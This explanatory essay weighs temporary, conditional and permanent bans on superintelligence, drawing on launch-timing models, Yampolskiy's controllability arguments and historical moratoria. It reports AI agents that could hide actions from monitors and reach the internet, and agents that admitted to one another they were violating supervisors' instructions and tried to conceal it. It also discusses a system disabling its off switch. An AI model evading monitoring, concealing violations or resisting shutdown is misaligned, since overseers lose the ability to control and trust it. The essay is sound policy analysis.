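OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

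The pause clearly improved security, and outsiders can at least partly understand the work that was done before it ended. It is less clear whether it ended at the right time. Each repair made the system safer, but finding so many flaws so quickly is evidence that others remain. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and the research group Redwood published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

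One restriction outlasted the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models in an offline copy of the web, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. Engadget reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards. The company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

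All of these delays were about containing and controlling particular models, and they ended within weeks. None required anyone to determine whether a superintelligence would be safe to launch. That question is much harder, so the length of these delays is little evidence of how long it would take to answer.

### Judges with a stake

OpenAI decided for itself when its pauses should end. According to its account of how it manages frontier risk, the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are less independent of OpenAI than an aviation regulator is of an aircraft maker.

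A judge who wants a system to pass can repeat the test until it does, without lying about any result. Suppose a company can run Bostrom's test five times, making small changes in between that don't affect the risk, and treats one pass as enough. A system with an 80 per cent launch risk would pass about two times in three. Requiring developers to register tests in advance and report every result would prevent this, if an outsider could check the records.

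Independent judges have biases too. People will blame a regulator for approving a launch that goes wrong, but hardly anyone will blame one for cancer deaths during an unnecessary year of delay, so regulators have a reason to delay. Governments that fear an enemy, by contrast, lean towards launching early. It may be best for technical assessors to estimate the risk and an elected body to decide whether to accept it.

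Companies have begun to ask for conditions that also bind their competitors. In September 2026, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved and humans became more capable. The company said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

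This would be a series of conditional delays, each triggered by a capability score based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first condition for ending a delay would be that developers can reliably monitor what the model does. Applying the same standards to all developers would remove the competitive disadvantage of caution, which led Anthropic to withdraw its pledge.

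The trigger is the weaker part of the design. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

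## Permanent delay: the case for and against

OpenAI described never building superintelligence as better than losing human control. For some campaigners, never building it is the goal. The case for a permanent ban makes four claims:

- Nobody will ever be able to make superintelligence safe enough.
- More limited AI can provide most of the benefits.
- Nobody has the right to take such a gamble on everyone else's behalf.
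- Humanity can flourish without superintelligence.

Few people defend all four, and some of the best-known defenders of one of them stop short of "never".

### Who wants a permanent ban

The protest group Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans. Most AI safety advocates have tried to influence companies and governments from the inside, but Stop AI favours civil disobedience, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The 2023 open letter calling for a pause asked for time to make AI safe, so good enough safety research could in principle meet its demand. Stop AI also objects to mass job loss, which such research might not prevent, because a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers wanted could still put everyone out of work.

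The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some offenders. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new department has its rules in place. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them while it lasted. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

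The bill's permanent ban covers more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. If it does, the bill could permanently ban a product that people already use.

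Other campaigns seem to call for a permanent ban but do not, or leave the matter open. ControlAI wants to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, which could mean an indefinite ban or a permanent one. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives the scientific condition in the article but not in the headline, so people who read only the headline could easily have thought that the signatories wanted a permanent ban.

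### Could anyone ever control a superintelligence?

If no amount of research can make superintelligence safe, there is no safe launch date to wait for. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates the problem with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

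With each step, the car makes more of the decision. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control, and may then make mistakes or act maliciously, or they can give control to a machine, but that neither option provides both control and safety. However, the passenger in the aligned car can still tell it to drive on. A superintelligence might likewise make most decisions and still accept correction. Yampolskiy doubts that it would, because a system can't reach its goals while switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

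Yampolskiy also collects mathematical arguments. One of them, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, concerns a checker that could tell whether any given program will harm people:

1. Suppose such a checker exists and is always right.
2. Write a program that first runs some harmless calculation, and harms people only if that calculation finishes.
3. The checker's verdict on this program would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes.
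4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can reveal this for every calculation, so the checker can't exist.

As Yampolskiy acknowledges, the proof shows only that no method can check arbitrary programs. Developers just need to build one program that they can check. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but a program that counts to ten and then quits clearly will. The proof doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could ever be that easy to check.

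In another proof, Yampolskiy argues that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves. For safety, people mainly need to predict whether a superintelligence will harm them.

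*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how experts argue about AI risk, reconstructs an argument from Yampolskiy that relies less on formal proofs. He argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a bug, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more while it modified itself. Nobody has done this with any complex software, and a single failure could be irreversible. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

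The comparison has some merit. Even if a superintelligence had only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. But a permanent ban would also have to succeed every year, stopping every government and company from building a superintelligence, while humanity avoided every other disaster. Neither course can guarantee safety forever, so the lack of a guarantee is not enough to choose between them.

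Some researchers reject the impossibility claim. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's reply that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every solution anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Yudkowsky also said that if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would feel "very relaxed" about its chances of solving the problem. That supports a very long delay, but not a permanent one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that failure so far is weak evidence of impossibility. He added that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned system and rivals would find it easier to agree not to build one.

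The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that nobody knows whether the control problem has a solution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the control of superintelligence as a subject for research. One difficulty it cites is Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics which suggests that a controller needs at least as wide a range of responses as the system it controls.

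Humanity might also survive a superintelligence that it couldn't control. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people controlling a superintelligence would be "like a fern controlling General Motors". He thinks survival would probably depend instead on alignment, meaning the system's goals would have to be good for people. Yampolskiy agrees that losing control doesn't necessarily mean catastrophe. Someone who thinks humans must stay in charge could reject even a benevolent superintelligence, but that is a judgement about what makes a future good, which a proof about computers can't settle.

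People also disagree about how much certainty to demand from safety measures. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, argues that a safety measure that only probably works is useless, because a superintelligence would find any gap in it. Jan Leike, who then led AI safety work at OpenAI, replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that a solution is either good enough or it isn't. Leike is right that the standard can't be perfection, but even a lower standard may be one that nobody can meet, and that would be enough for the case against launching.

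### Are limited AI tools enough?

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building "Tool AI". Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A Go-playing program is very capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. He would allow both of these and, with much more care, systems that combine two of the three properties.

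Aguirre expects people to get almost everything they want this way. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that medicine already has plenty of talented researchers, and that better tools would let them achieve far more. He also suggests joining several limited systems into a larger one that people can monitor. For systems that act on their own, he wants a justified estimate of the chance of failure, as in a safety case.

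Aguirre admits that cures would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". His estimate that humanity might lose "surprisingly little" rests on judgement rather than measurement. If medical progress is slow mainly because trials on patients take years, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage and humanity would lose less from the ban. If the main obstacle is that nobody understands ageing well enough, the loss could be very large.

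Keeping tools limited may also be difficult. The AI systems that now do research inside AI companies are useful largely because they are general, capable and able to work for hours without help. Rules that kept people involved in every important decision would slow these systems down, so companies would always have a reason to loosen the rules. Aguirre himself answers "maybe" when he considers whether people can manage powerful tools, and he is most hopeful about tools comparable to the best systems at the time he wrote.

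In his conclusion, *The choice before us*, Aguirre writes that humanity could still decide to go further, given strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue, so he doesn't rule out superintelligence for good. He also argues that waiting keeps its benefits available for later, whereas a failed launch would destroy them. Supporters of a permanent ban can't use that argument, because a permanent ban would also give up those benefits.

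### Who may take the gamble?

According to Axios, Sanders wrote that "people throughout the world must determine that future", not a few technology companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Häggström also wanted most of humanity to consent first.

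The need for consent supports a conditional delay, because a majority that can refuse a launch can also approve one. It would justify a permanent ban only if each person had a veto, since at least one of eight billion people will always object. But a veto for everyone would also count against the ban, because people who would die without new medicine have not agreed to give it up.

American polling does not show a majority for permanent delay either. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64 per cent of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is a conditional delay. Only 5 per cent support the present, unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence",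 but that goes beyond the figures, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

Later generations can't vote on whether to build superintelligence now. They can repeal a ban passed by the present generation, but they will never exist if a launch kills everyone. This difference is a strong reason for the present generation not to gamble, and also a reason to leave the ban open to repeal.

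### Flourishing or stagnation?

Never building superintelligence might be a catastrophe in itself. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Maturity means close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
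- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irreparably bad.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

If humanity needs superintelligence to reach technological maturity, a successful permanent ban is an existential catastrophe under this classification, even if everybody lives comfortably for a million years. But putting stagnation in the same category as extinction doesn't make the two equally bad.

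Here *v* is the value of a future without superintelligence, as a share of the value of a future in which superintelligence goes well. Bostrom (2003) imagined ten billion people around each of ten trillion stars. If humanity could never leave Earth without superintelligence, a utilitarian who counts every life equally would put *v* at about one ten-trillionth. If people could settle the stars without it, but started ten thousand years later, *v* would be almost 1, because ten thousand years is a tiny fraction of the billions of years available. For this utilitarian, *v* depends almost entirely on what technology can achieve without superintelligence.

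Futerman, who distinguished moratoria from slowing, thinks a world with drastically slower progress could flourish, and suspects that anyone who insists on reaching every possible technology is treating progress as an end in itself. Futerman also thinks that with enough time and good narrow AI, people might reach large parts of science without an autonomous superintelligence. A critic replied that many areas of science are probably out of reach without superintelligence, but nobody can test either view yet.

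Some people would put *v* above 1. Aguirre expects that, even in the best outcome, machines would think, plan, decide and create for people, who would become "spoiled children". Anyone who prefers ordinary human life to that has a reason never to launch, however safe it is.

### How background risk adds up

In Binder's model, never launching can be best only if background risk shrinks towards zero. If that risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of survival halves about every 690 years. It eventually falls below the 1 per cent chance of lasting survival that even a launch with a 99 per cent risk would offer.

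This rules out "never" as a policy for all time, but it matters little for centuries. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a ban takes about 357 years to expose humanity to as much risk as an immediate launch with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and about 2,300 years if that chance is 90 per cent. A government that faces a launch risk of 30 per cent and has no prospect of lowering it can therefore ban superintelligence for the lifetimes of its citizens' great-grandchildren without reducing humanity's chance of surviving that long.

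A permanent ban works in the long run only if background risk also falls quickly enough. If that risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and falls by about 0.45 per cent of its value each year, halving roughly every 155 years, the total risk for all time is 20 per cent. If it instead fell to half its starting level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, catastrophe would eventually be certain, though humanity would still have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

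### Cures, wealth and the people alive now

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argues that AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for ageing and disease. Barnett adds that the losses from a pause may keep growing while safety research brings diminishing returns. If so, a permanent pause would have a worse balance of losses and benefits than any temporary one.

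For people alive today, a permanent ban is hardly worse than a delay of a century, because almost all of them would die without seeing superintelligence either way. The extra harm falls on later generations. At current rates, about 6 billion people would die in each century, and many of them might have lived far longer with a successful superintelligence. Aguirre replies that cures are of little use if AI leads to global conflict or social collapse, and that tools would bring many of the cures anyway. The loss is therefore the difference between medicine with superintelligence and medicine with good tools, which could be small for a patient with a common cancer and large for someone hoping to live for a thousand years.

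Barnett also doubted that the danger was great enough to justify giving this up. In 2023 he pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality, although earlier arguments for catastrophe had assumed that human values would be very hard to specify. He expected ordinary commercial pressure to make most advanced AI systems kinder and more patient than most people.

An AI system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide the violation. This weakens the argument that a system will behave well because it understands human values, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

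### Must either science or freedom end?

The same critic of Futerman argued that an indefinite moratorium leads to one of two existential catastrophes. If the rest of science continues, better chips and methods will make superintelligence steadily easier to build, so the authorities will need to watch more and more people and computers. If society avoids this by stopping all science, progress ends. The critic would still welcome a moratorium of years or decades that was eventually lifted. Barnett similarly fears that a ban lasting more than a few decades would need a global police state.

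Futerman replies that protective technology can advance too. A moratorium can last if the technical and social means of enforcing it improve faster than the means of building superintelligence. Narrow AI could help inspectors detect violations and help society defend itself against a rogue system. Futerman accepts that the world would eventually have to drastically slow some areas of science, but not science as a whole, and expects a mixture of the critic's two outcomes, with neither in an extreme form.

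Whether a permanent ban can last depends on whether protection improves faster than the means of evasion, and even a small difference is decisive if it is sustained for long enough. Suppose the chance of someone breaking the ban and building superintelligence is 0.5 per cent in the first year. If protection improves faster and this chance falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, the chance that anyone ever succeeds is about 22 per cent. If evasion improves faster and the yearly chance rises by 2 per cent of its value instead, the chance that someone succeeds within a century is about 80 per cent.

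The example shows that a lasting ban is possible in principle, but not which technology will improve faster. The authorities can influence this by funding protective work and restricting the most dangerous research, but some research advances both protective and dangerous technology. Better chips make both monitoring and training cheaper, and a breakthrough in neuroscience might cure dementia and also suggest a more efficient way to build AI. Many protective technologies would also be surveillance tools. Futerman's reply shows how a ban might survive without ending science, but it is less reassuring about privacy.

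Futerman is unsure how long a moratorium could or should last, but thinks "well beyond decades" would seem desirable if it were feasible. The critic wants an eventual launch, so the two could support the same moratorium for its first thirty years.

### When never launching is best

Binder's model can also cover the choice never to launch, once it includes the value of a future without superintelligence. Never launching is best if

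v × S(forever) > the highest value of S(T) × (1 − p(T)).

As before, *S* is the chance of surviving background risk and *p* is the launch risk, here for a launch *T* years from now. *S(forever)* is the chance of surviving for all time if nobody ever launches.

Suppose that launch risk is 30 per cent, that no research can lower it, and that background risk over all time totals 20 per cent. Waiting to launch then gains nothing, so the best time to launch is immediately, with a 70 per cent chance of success. Never launching is worth 0.8 if a future without superintelligence is just as good as one with it (*v* = 1), and 0.4 if it is half as good (*v* = 0.5), compared with 0.7 for launching immediately. The two choices are equal when *v* is 0.875.

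| Value of a future without superintelligence (*v*) | Never launching wins if launch risk stays above (total background risk 20%) | Never launching wins if launch risk stays above (total background risk 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 95% |

In his debate with Hunt, Yampolskiy put the chance of aligned and controllable AI at about 1 per cent. If that is also the chance of a successful launch, and total background risk is 20 per cent, never launching is better if *v* is above about 0.013. Someone that pessimistic can support a permanent ban even if most of humanity's potential depends on superintelligence.

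The result changes if research can lower launch risk. Suppose research cuts that risk from 30 to 5 per cent in 30 years, while background risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and gradually falls, adding up to 20 per cent over all time. Launching after 30 years then has about a 92 per cent chance of success. Never launching could be the better choice only if *v* were above 1.15, meaning that life without superintelligence was better than life with a successful one. Most of the case for "never" therefore depends on launch risk staying high or on human life losing something important even if the launch succeeds.

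The model assumes that a permanent ban holds. Any chance that somebody breaks it and launches a dangerous system has to be counted as background risk, which makes the ban less attractive. Binder's assumption that a successful launch ends all background risk, by contrast, tilts the model towards launching.

### What the two camps would do first

People who want to launch eventually and people who never want to launch could support many of the same policies for the next few decades. In Binder's example with a 20 per cent launch risk, the best launch date is 29 years away, so both camps would oppose a launch until then. Both would want a treaty that stops dangerous training runs, inspectors who can find hidden ones, and lower background risk, for example through better defences against pandemics. Lowering background risk matters more under a permanent ban, because the risk would have to stay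 low for all time.

Supporters of permanent delay and those who plan to launch eventually would disagree about research on aligning superintelligence. Those who plan to launch need it, because waiting helps only if the risk of launching falls. Hunt argues in Scientific American that such research merely enables companies to build ever more powerful systems in the hope that someone will find a solution in time. Yampolskiy believes control is impossible, but he told Hunt that the research might raise the chance of success from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent.

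On Yampolskiy's figures, the research is worth doing only if it barely raises the chance of a launch. Suppose a permanent ban that holds is worth 0.72 (a *v* of 0.9 and a total background risk of 20 per cent), and there is an even chance that somebody launches anyway. If research doubled the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, an increase of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a launch would cancel the benefit. Research that raised the chance of success from 70 to 95 per cent would be worthwhile even if it made a launch certain.

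The camps would also treat existing AI systems differently. People who plan to launch would keep some of the most capable models in secure laboratories to test safety methods, along with the chips to run them and staff who understand them. Supporters of a permanent ban think the ban would be most likely to fail at these laboratories, since a government could seize them or a thief could steal the models. They would rather dismantle the laboratories and let the expertise fade. Rebuilding might take years if they later changed their minds.

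People who plan to launch would write an exit condition into the law and fund the institution that judges whether it has been met. Supporters of a permanent ban would make it as hard as possible to repeal. Their best reason is that a later government might lift the ban too soon. Suppose again that a permanent ban is worth 0.72, and that a launch has a 95 per cent chance of success if the ban is lifted at the right time but only 20 per cent if it is lifted too soon. Leaving out the risk during the wait, lifting the ban at the right time gains 0.23 and lifting it too soon loses 0.52. An exit is therefore worth having only if later governments are more than about 2.3 times as likely to lift the ban at the right time as to lift it too soon.

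## Whether temporary delays become permanent

A later government could also lift a ban too late, or never lift it. Matthew Barnett made this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* in 2023, six months after an open letter asked for a six-month pause. He put the chance of an indefinite pause on advanced AI at 10 to 50 per cent.

### What the estimate covers

Barnett's figure is for legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date. He counts an AI system as advanced if it can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost of less than $25 per hour of thinking.

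A ban that a legislature repealed after 12 years could meet this definition, so the figure covers more than permanent delays. Barnett considered a ban lasting centuries but didn't find it particularly plausible. The figure also differs from the chance that a temporary pause, once started, becomes indefinite. A temporary pause would add ten percentage points to the total if it had a 20% chance of happening and then a 50% chance of becoming indefinite, or if it were certain to happen and had a 10% chance of becoming indefinite.

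He saw three ways to get there:

- Governments could write an indefinite ban into law from the start, out of the kind of fear people now have of human cloning.
- They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did with its 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy.
- They could make the rules so strict that development stops although it remains legal. Barnett compares this with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules.

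Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, mainly because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. He also thought that people with other aims, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs, would campaign for the pause. The growing overhang could make a government more reluctant each year to lift it.

Some people who replied to the essay were less worried. One wanted a moratorium to lead to strong, permanent restrictions, and thought it foolhardy to forgo a stop button just because the extra time might prove unnecessary. Another argued that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause comes from outcomes other than an indefinite pause.

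### Putting off the launch again

A launch could keep slipping without anyone deciding against it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but balks at the edge. People often give far more weight to what is about to happen than to what is a little further off, which is called hyperbolic discounting. A government could sincerely choose a launch date, put it off when the day came, and choose another.

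The launch date could also slip even if everyone's preferences were consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, and would prefer a launch in 30 years. After 30 years, their successors may have their own reasons to wait. As in Bostrom's timing models, this is most likely if safety progress is slow, but it could also happen for reasons that have little to do with safety.

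Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement. He worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A government can keep a ban for longer than it should, especially if the ban came from a mass movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development can't continue anywhere. The enforcement that helps keep a ban from failing early therefore also makes it more likely to outlast its purpose.

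A ban can last forever only if lifting it keeps getting harder, so inertia alone doesn't make it permanent. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a government lifts the ban, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten years but only a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty. If the yearly chance instead starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, there is about a 36 per cent chance that nobody ever lifts the ban.

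### What ends a delay early

Barnett also argued that a long pause would be hard to maintain, since a country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. A pause could therefore be hard to lift in the countries that obey it and still end when another country cheats. Whoever was least willing to wait would then start the intelligence explosion, which is probably a more dangerous failure than permanent delay.

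Companies that lose money during a pause will also lobby to end it. AI companies' self-imposed pauses in 2026 ended within weeks.

A change of government can end a delay or tighten it. The Biden administration's rules on risky pathogen research were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of the most dangerous experiments.

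### Nine earlier delays

| Delay | When it was due to end | Length | Enforcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Condition: a conference assesses the hazards | 7 months | Voluntary | Scientists resumed under strict rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Date: after one year | Almost 3 years | Monitoring from abroad | The Soviet Union resumed, then the United States |
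| Nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space, 1963 | Neither | 63 years so far | Treaty, with monitoring from abroad | Still in force |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Condition: a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Loss of federal money | Funding resumed, with reviews |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2025 | Condition: a new policy | 14 months | Loss of federal money | The new policy banned funding |
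| Commercial whaling, from 1985–86 | Neither, but a review by 1990 | About 40 years so far | National laws, with opt-outs | Still in force |
| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Date: after three months | About 3 months | Orders from regulators | Parliament voted to close all reactors |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Mostly neither | Varies by country | Criminal law and funding rules | Mostly still in force |
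| Antarctic mining, from 1998 | Neither, but a review is possible from 2048 | 28 years so far | National laws under a treaty | Still in force |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best example of a conditional delay that worked. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop research that combined genes from different species until an international conference had assessed the dangers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere complied, although no law required it. About 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously, that work should resume under strict rules.

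The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the detailed guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, up to airlocks and showers on exit. Some also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines allowed for amendments, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Much of that evidence came from contained experiments done after the restart. People would probably have survived if one of those experiments had gone wrong, but a failed launch of superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

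### The test moratorium that outlived its date

Barnett divided moratoriums into those that governments quickly lifted and those that they later wrote into law as indefinite bans. His first group contains the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding and a partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His second group contains the moratoriums on cloning and germline editing, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he described as a moratorium on above-ground tests that became law in 1963.

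In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing "atomic and hydrogen weapons", including underground tests, for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained that the Soviet Union was still testing a week after the negotiations began. The moratorium survived, and in 1959 he extended it by two months over objections from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported.

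Eisenhower then let the nuclear testing moratorium expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption first. Neither superpower tested for another 20 months, longer than the official moratorium had lasted. Resuming first would have hurt either side politically, so the expiry date had little effect.

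The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Both governments had been under pressure from their militaries. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they became routine.

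A temporary ban on all nuclear tests collapsed, and two years later governments agreed on a narrower ban with no end date. The narrower ban may have lasted partly because it let them keep developing weapons. France and China ignored it and tested in the atmosphere for years.

### The pause that came back

Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. In October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses until it adopted a new policy. It named an advisory board to lead the deliberations, promised to announce when the pause ended, and aimed to finish in under a year.

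NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after more than three years, on 19 December 2017, the day the government published its new framework. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency had continued to fund some of these experiments during the pause.

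When Barnett wrote, this was a fair example of a moratorium that had ended, though not quickly. Trump's order then started another suspension, again meant to last until a new policy was complete, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. The policy was due in September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

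虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some scientists say the wording is too vague for researchers to tell in advance which experiments would break the rules. Barnett's third route works similarly, since researchers who can't tell where the limit is may avoid even permitted work.

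The 2014 and 2025 pauses had almost the same exit condition, the adoption of a policy. The 2017 policy allowed funding to resume, and the 2026 policy banned it. An exit condition that only requires officials to adopt new rules does not determine whether the work will restart.

### Reactors, whales, embryos and Antarctica

Barnett's main example of an extended pause is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended a recent extension of the reactors' operating lives for three months and shut down the oldest plants. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last ones closed in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the extension was less than a year old. The moratorium revived a policy that already had strong support. The case shows that a temporary pause can quickly become permanent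 when many people already wanted a permanent ban, but it is weaker evidence that pauses become permanent without that support.

The whaling ban departed further from its original plan. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. Its scientists later developed a method for calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted but never used to set a commercial quota. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can keep them at zero. Norway objected to the ban and still hunts whales, while Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

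The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any of the treaty's voting members can request a conference to review the ban, but it stays in force unless a binding set of rules for mining replaces it.

Many countries ban reproductive cloning with no end date, and most bans on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, have no end date either. Since late 2015, a clause in the yearly US spending law has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. The clause expires with each law, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it.

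### What nine cases can show

Six of the nine delays were temporary, if whaling counts because of its promised review. In three of the six, the activity resumed, and the other three became indefinite bans. Even if the six were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of temporary delays that become indefinite would run from 12 to 88 per cent.

The cases aren't a random sample, because writers are more likely to remember bans that are famous or still in force than pauses that ended on time without dispute. They also aren't fully independent, since the two pauses on pathogen research took place in the same country and affected some of the same laboratories.

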